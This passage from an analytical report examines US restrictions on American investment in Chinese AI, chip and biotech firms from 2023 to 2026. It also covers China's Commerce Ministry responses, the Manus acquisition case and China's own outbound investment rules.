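In the same statement, the ministry said that many American companies and business associations feared losing the Chinese market to competitors from other countries. American businesses did raise such concerns. The U.S. Department of the Treasury received 60 letters about its plans in 2023 and more than 40 about the draft rule in 2024, and it summarised the objections when it published the final rule.

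One commenter predicted that American venture capital firms would lose deals while they checked whether a company had Chinese ties. A few feared that start-ups in advanced fields would turn to foreign investors and drift away from the United States. Two said that American semiconductor and car businesses would fall behind foreign competitors. Another complained that regulatory changes in China were making information about Chinese companies harder to obtain, so Beijing was responsible for part of the cost of complying.

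The ministry went further than these complaints when it spoke of American companies giving up the Chinese market. The Treasury restricted stakes, joint ventures, new facilities and certain loans, but not sales, so an American chipmaker could still sell in China whatever the export controls allowed. A carmaker that needed a Chinese partner to develop self-driving software had more reason to worry, because it might have to report the joint venture or abandon it.

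Few of the businesses seem to have wanted the same thing as the ministry. According to the Treasury's summary, they mostly asked for clearer definitions and a narrower scope, and several supported the rule's aim. The summary comes from the agency that turned down many of their requests, but the US-China Business Council took a similar position in public. The council welcomed the administration's "targeted" approach in August 2023. In *USCBC Urges Treasury Department to Provide Further Guidance* (2024), it complained of "undue impediments on American companies" but still supported the security aim, and asked for guidance on matters such as what counts as a joint venture.

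The Treasury responded that the rule would affect a "relatively modest" number of deals and that the costs would be small compared with the investment opportunities. It accepted that foreign money might replace American money and said it would encourage allies to adopt similar rules. The complaint about foreign competitors was reasonable, because the European Commission and Britain were still considering in October 2024 whether to adopt such rules.

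### Investment before and after the order

The harm to American investors also depends on how much they would have invested without the order, and most of the decline in their venture capital investment in China came before Biden signed it. According to Reuters figures that Global Times cited in August 2023, this investment fell by 71 percent in 2022. At the pace of the months before the order, the total for 2023 would have been about $2 billion, or 6 percent of the 2021 level.

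The prospect of restrictions may still have contributed, because newspapers had reported the plan since February 2023 and investors could have become cautious before the order was signed. Congress was also putting pressure on them. The Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre reported that on 18 July the House Select Committee wrote to GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Walden International and Qualcomm Ventures about their investments in Chinese AI and chip companies. But the steep fall in 2022 came before all of this, when China's pandemic lockdowns and its campaign against its own technology companies had made investors wary.

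The 8.4 percent fall in total foreign investment that Gao reported for January to September 2023 is weak evidence of the order's effect. The figure covers every country and industry, and Biden signed the order more than seven months into the period. The rule could not directly affect deals until 2 January 2025, seven weeks before the ministry's February statement, so any earlier effect would have come from investors acting in anticipation.

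A better test would compare American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies with American investment in Chinese companies outside the rule, before and after January 2025. It would also check whether European or Gulf investors replaced the Americans. Without that comparison, the ministry's claim of serious harm to American businesses is unproven. Judging by the sums, the immediate loss was probably small because little American venture capital was left to restrict, but a rule that remains in force could also prevent a recovery.

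### February 2025 and the missing countermeasures

President Donald Trump kept the rule when he returned to office. On 21 February 2025 he issued the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum that called for tighter screening of Chinese investment in the United States. He also said his administration was considering new limits on American investment in China in fields including biotechnology and aerospace.

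The Commerce Ministry responded the next day, according to Xinhua's *Commerce ministry* (2025). It now also defended Chinese investors in the United States, saying tighter reviews would seriously damage their confidence. It said the planned limits on American investment would "further distort" investment between the two countries, and urged Washington to follow international investment and trade rules, without naming any. The Foreign Ministry, too, now stressed the harm to the United States. Its spokesman Lin Jian said two days later that shutting out Chinese companies would hurt American economic interests, according to Xinhua's *China rebukes US over new investment curbs, vows to defend interests* (2025).

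Xinhua's reports of the October 2024 and February 2025 statements do not include the request to lift the existing restrictions. The reports are summaries, so the ministry may have repeated the request, but in both statements it seems to have focused more on how Washington should define national security and treat investors.

The ministry also ended its February statement by promising "necessary measures", eighteen months after Shu promised measures based on the assessment. Reports of its later statements mention neither the assessment nor its results. China does not appear to have officially tied any countermeasure in this period to the order. The licensing of gallium and germanium cannot have been a response to the signing, because China announced it in July 2023.

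China did retaliate over other matters. On 3 December 2024 the ministry announced that it would in principle stop licensing exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, so its earlier assurance that the controls did not target any country no longer held. The announcement came one day after Washington tightened its export controls on chips and five weeks after the Treasury issued the investment rule. On 4 February 2025, as new American tariffs took effect, the ministry placed export controls on tungsten and four other metals and blacklisted two American companies. It did not present either step as a response to the investment restrictions. Punishing American investors would have worked against its efforts to attract them.

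## September 2025 to December 2026: wider US restrictions and China's own investment controls

On 13 September 2025, the day before Chinese and American negotiators began trade talks in Madrid, the Commerce Ministry opened an "anti-discrimination" inquiry into US measures against China's chip industry. China's Foreign Trade Law allows countermeasures against countries that discriminate against China in trade, so the inquiry could have led to retaliation over Biden's order. The ministry had reserved the right to retaliate in August 2023.

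### Two inquiries into American restrictions

The ministry's announcement did not name the order, however. It listed tariffs on Chinese chips, export controls, American warnings about using Huawei's AI chips, and investment limits under the CHIPS and Science Act. That 2022 law subsidises chip factories in the United States and limits how far recipients can expand advanced production in China. Biden's order applies to all American investors, whether or not they receive subsidies.

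The ministry listed US export rules by month, up to January 2025, but left out the Treasury's October 2024 investment rule. It could still have examined that rule under a catch-all clause on other discriminatory measures against Chinese chips. When it explained the inquiry to the press, it gave tariff investigations and export controls as examples. The ministry may have left the investment rule out because the law concerns discrimination "in trade", and buying a stake in a company is not trade. But it did include the investment limits in the CHIPS Act, so this can't be the whole explanation.

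Feng's *China Probes US Chips for Dumping Practices, US IC Measures for Discrimination* reported that the inquiry was due to last three months, with a possible extension. At the end of October, Xi and Trump agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, including antitrust and anti-dumping cases. It is unclear whether that promise covered the anti-discrimination inquiry, which concerned US government measures rather than companies' conduct.

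The ministry came closer to citing the investment restrictions on 27 March 2026, when it opened an inquiry into American practices that disrupt global supply chains. Geopolitechs' *China Launches Two Trade Barrier Investigations After US 301 Actions on China* (2026) translates one of the ministry's examples as "restricting or prohibiting two-way investment in key areas". American limits on investment in China fit that description, though the ministry again named no order or statute. The main trigger for the inquiry was probably the new tariff investigations that Washington had announced about two weeks earlier.

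If the ministry finds a trade barrier, it can seek talks, bring a case at the WTO or impose restrictions of its own. The US investment rules would be hard to challenge this way. According to Geopolitechs, the ministry must find that a measure unreasonably restricts Chinese goods, services or investment entering the other country's market, and a ban on Americans buying stakes in Chinese start-ups does not keep any of these out of the United States. The ministry has extended the inquiry to 27 December 2026 because of its complexity, according to Xinhua's *China extends trade barrier probes into U.S. actions to Dec. 27* (2026).

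### The COINS Act

On 18 December 2025 the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) became law as part of the annual US defence bill. It wrote the existing division between prohibited and notifiable transactions into statute. It also extended the rules to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to high-performance computing, supercomputing and hypersonic systems. The act authorised sanctions on certain companies with Chinese ties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026).

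The Act made it harder for Washington to grant the Commerce Ministry's November 2023 request. At that time, Biden could have dropped the plan on his own authority. Revoking the 2023 order today would leave the statute in place, so the restrictions would remain until Congress voted to end them or the Act's provisions expired after seven years.

Congress left most of the technical definitions to the Treasury. It also allowed, but did not require, the Treasury to publish a database of the foreign companies covered, which would save investors some of the work of identifying them.

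### The October 2026 proposal

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used that discretion broadly in the draft rule he released on 22 October 2026. *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), a client guide from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the main changes. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, also covers them in its analysis *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*.

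| | Rule in force since January 2025 | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Ban, duty to report or neither, depending on the system's use and training computation | Ban on investing in developers of any AI system |
| Biotechnology | Not covered | Ban covering drug compounds, biofuels, gene-sequencing technology, laboratory automation, brain-computer interfaces and other fields |
| Chips | Ban for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment; duty to report for other chips | Ban extended to high-bandwidth memory, radiation-hardened chips and some optical parts for data centres; duty to report extended to more equipment |
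| Companies on US blacklists | Ban in some cases | Ban on any deal that would otherwise be reportable, with more lists covered, including the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies |
| Companies based outside China | Covered mainly through Chinese ownership | Also covered if Chinese persons can direct the management, or if the main business is in China |

The Treasury now calls AI systems "super intelligence systems". Its definition covers anything that runs on an AI model, including industrial robots, drones and self-driving cars, whereas superintelligence ordinarily means AI far more capable than any human. An American can currently invest, without filing a report, in a Chinese company that uses its own small AI system to sort parcels. Under the Treasury's definition, that investment would be prohibited.

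Rhodium Group explained that the Treasury dropped the computation thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. The old threshold did have this weakness, since DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest Chinese models when it appeared, used about a third of the computation that would have triggered a ban. That is a reason to lower the threshold or find a better measure, but it does not explain why a parcel-sorting system threatens American security.

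The biotechnology ban also went beyond what the Act required, since Congress had not listed that field. Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to start by requiring reports, so it could learn where the risks were, and to ban at most a few niches with clear military uses.

The Treasury has little public evidence on how much investment is at stake. Investors sent it about 100 notifications of chip and AI deals in the first 21 months of the existing rule, or roughly five a month, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the text of the proposal. The count omits deals that were already banned and deals that investors abandoned, so it doesn't measure how much investment the rule deterred. But it suggests that few Americans were still making reportable investments.

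Purchases of publicly traded shares would remain exempt, as ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) reported. The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026, and the Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027.

### The Commerce Ministry's reply

On Saturday 24 October, a ministry spokesperson responded to the proposal with "grave concern" and "firm opposition" and called it discriminatory, according to Xinhua's *China voices firm opposition to U.S. proposal to expand outbound investment curbs* (2026). The ministry kept some of its arguments from 10 August 2023 and replaced others.

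| Point | 10 August 2023 | 24 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Departs from market principles | Yes | Yes |
| Interferes with normal business | Yes | Yes |
| Undermines the economic and trade order | Yes | Yes |
| Decoupling under the guise of de-risking | Yes | No |
| Makes supply chains less secure | Yes | No |
| Discriminates against China | No | Yes |
| Overstretches national security | No | Yes |
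| Breaks the consensus between the two presidents | No | Yes |
| Harms American companies | No | Yes |
| Gives up the opportunities of China's market | No | Yes |
| Reserves the right to take measures | Yes | Yes |

Most of the additions had appeared in other ministry statements since 2023. The most distinctive was the appeal to China's market, which was a sales pitch to American companies as much as an argument against the rule. The spokesperson said the country's "super-large market" had immense potential and that investing in China was investing in the future.

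The ministry first complained of a broken consensus in June 2024, referring to one between Xi and Biden. It now made the same complaint about a consensus between Xi and Trump, who had met twice in the previous six months. The spokesperson did not cite any promise by Trump about investment. The Treasury also had to propose some rule, because Congress had ordered it to carry out the Act. China had better grounds to complain about the proposal's breadth, since Bessent chose to include biotechnology and every kind of AI.

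The charge of discrimination is fair in practice. The proposal covers five other countries, but US sanctions already bar most American investors from Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and few would fund AI companies in Venezuela anyway. The additional lists of companies also focus on China. Security concerns may still justify the unequal treatment.

The ministry did not use what had become its best argument. In October 2024 it had claimed that the American ban would hit whole industries with little link to security. That was an overstatement at the time, but it is much closer to the truth about the proposal, which would ban investment in any company that develops AI. The spokesperson spoke only in general terms of overstretching national security, and gave no example of a harmless company that the proposal would cut off.

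John Crowley, head of the industry lobby Biotechnology Innovation Organization, warned that overly broad restrictions could weaken American biotechnology. "We cannot restrict our way to success," he said, according to People's Daily's *Proposed US investment curbs slammed* (2026). American drug companies want access to Chinese discoveries, and Rhodium Group noted that European competitors would remain free to pursue them. This supports the ministry's claim that American companies would suffer, at least in that industry.

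The ministry's own figures suggest less damage so far. They show that American investment in China rose 7.7 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to People's Daily. The total covers every industry, so investment in AI and chips could still have fallen, but there is no sign in it that the existing rule had driven American companies away from China in general.

The Straits Times' *China urges US to halt proposed expansion of outbound investment curbs* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the ministry had urged the United States to stop expanding the restrictions. In the full Chinese text, which the financial news outlet Yicai published, the spokesperson asked Washington to respect the laws of the market economy, stop overstretching national security, stop politicising trade and create good conditions for cooperation. Meeting these requests would presumably mean abandoning much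 of the proposal. However, the ministry did not explicitly ask Washington to withdraw it, whereas in November 2023 it had directly asked for the restrictions to be removed.

### Manus and China's controls on foreign capital

By the time of this reply, China had blocked a prominent American investment, Meta's purchase of Manus. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had announced the deal in December 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. Its Chinese founders started the business in China and then moved it to Singapore.

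The Commerce Ministry opened an inquiry in January 2026 into whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, ordered the companies to unwind the deal. The NDRC houses China's security review of foreign investment, which is similar to the screening of foreign takeovers by a US government committee.

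The ministry announced its inquiry and the NDRC published its decision, but the evidence for a wider limit on American investment is weaker. The press reported that officials had told ByteDance and the AI model developers Moonshot AI and StepFun to refuse American capital unless the government approved it. Without a published order, it is unclear how firm that instruction was, how long it was meant to last or how many other companies received it.

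### China's rules for its own investors

China also tightened control over outbound investment. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a regulation in June 2026 that took effect on 1 July. The NDRC followed with detailed measures on 22 October, the same day as the Treasury's proposal, according to Xinhua's *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026). The shared date is weak evidence of a connection, because each agency was implementing legislation from months earlier.

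The NDRC's measures took effect on 1 December and replaced rules from 2017. Chinese investors need approval for projects in sensitive places, such as conflict zones, and in sensitive industries, such as weapons development. They must register other direct investments with the NDRC or, for smaller projects by local companies, with provincial authorities. Global Times' *China's revised administrative measures for outbound investment take effect* (2026) set out these requirements and quoted Tian Yun, an economist in Beijing, who said the authorities were encouraging companies to invest abroad "rather than restricting them". Some Western media had accused China of building an "economic fortress" to keep capital and technology at home.

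Tian's description fits most ordinary projects, which need only registration. China's outbound investment also grew from $158.3 billion in 2017 to $213.6 billion in 2025. But the new measures also give officials considerable power over foreigners. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), if a foreign company harms the rights of Chinese investors, China can bar it from investing in the country or forbid Chinese companies to deal with it. Kommersant found the NDRC's explanation of what counts as harm somewhat vague.

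Global Times linked these powers to cases in which foreign governments had discriminated against Chinese investors or forced them to hand over technical data or sell assets. The American investment rules mainly hurt Chinese companies seeking investment at home, so the powers are not a direct answer to those rules. Officials might stretch the powers to cover that complaint, but they did not present them that way.

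### Whether China contradicted itself

In August 2023 the Commerce Ministry objected that Washington was interfering in companies' normal business decisions. Beijing later overruled one such decision, Meta's purchase of Manus. If the ministry meant that governments should leave private investment alone, China has broken that principle. It was already doing so in 2023, because its 2017 rules required Chinese companies to register foreign projects or seek approval for them.

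The ministry could reply that it never objected to all interference. Most large economies, including the United States, review foreign takeovers, and the NDRC used this ordinary power to rule on one deal, Meta's attempt to buy a whole company, including technology that Chinese engineers had developed. On this view, Biden's order created a new power because it restricted Americans from buying even small private stakes across whole fields of technology in another country, without reviewing deals individually. China could add that Washington moved first, and that a country can oppose a practice while protecting itself from others who use it.

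This is a reasonable defence of reviewing takeovers, but Manus is a difficult case for it. The company had moved to Singapore, so China was claiming authority over the sale of a business based in a third country. The Treasury had also treated Manus as Chinese when it examined an investment in the company by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury struggled to justify that review because of the move to Singapore, and the new proposal's wider definition of a Chinese company is probably meant to avoid the same problem.

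The defence also weakens the ministry's original argument. Beijing acted on Manus because it believed a change of ownership could move valuable technology abroad, much as Washington believes investors bring know-how into China. China can still argue that the American rules are too broad, because a takeover usually transfers more than a minority stake does. But it can no longer object to them simply because they interfere with business decisions. It has to show that the security risk is too small to justify them, and the ministry has not tried to do that for any of the technologies concerned.

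The reported instruction to the AI companies would be harder to defend. If the reports are accurate, China singled out investors from one country and made ordinary fundraising depend on official permission, which is close to what the ministry had accused Washington of doing. China could call the instruction a temporary response to American restrictions, but it would first have to acknowledge that the instruction existed. The instruction would also weaken the ministry's October 2026 appeal to American investors, because lifting the US rules would not by itself let them buy into Moonshot AI or StepFun.
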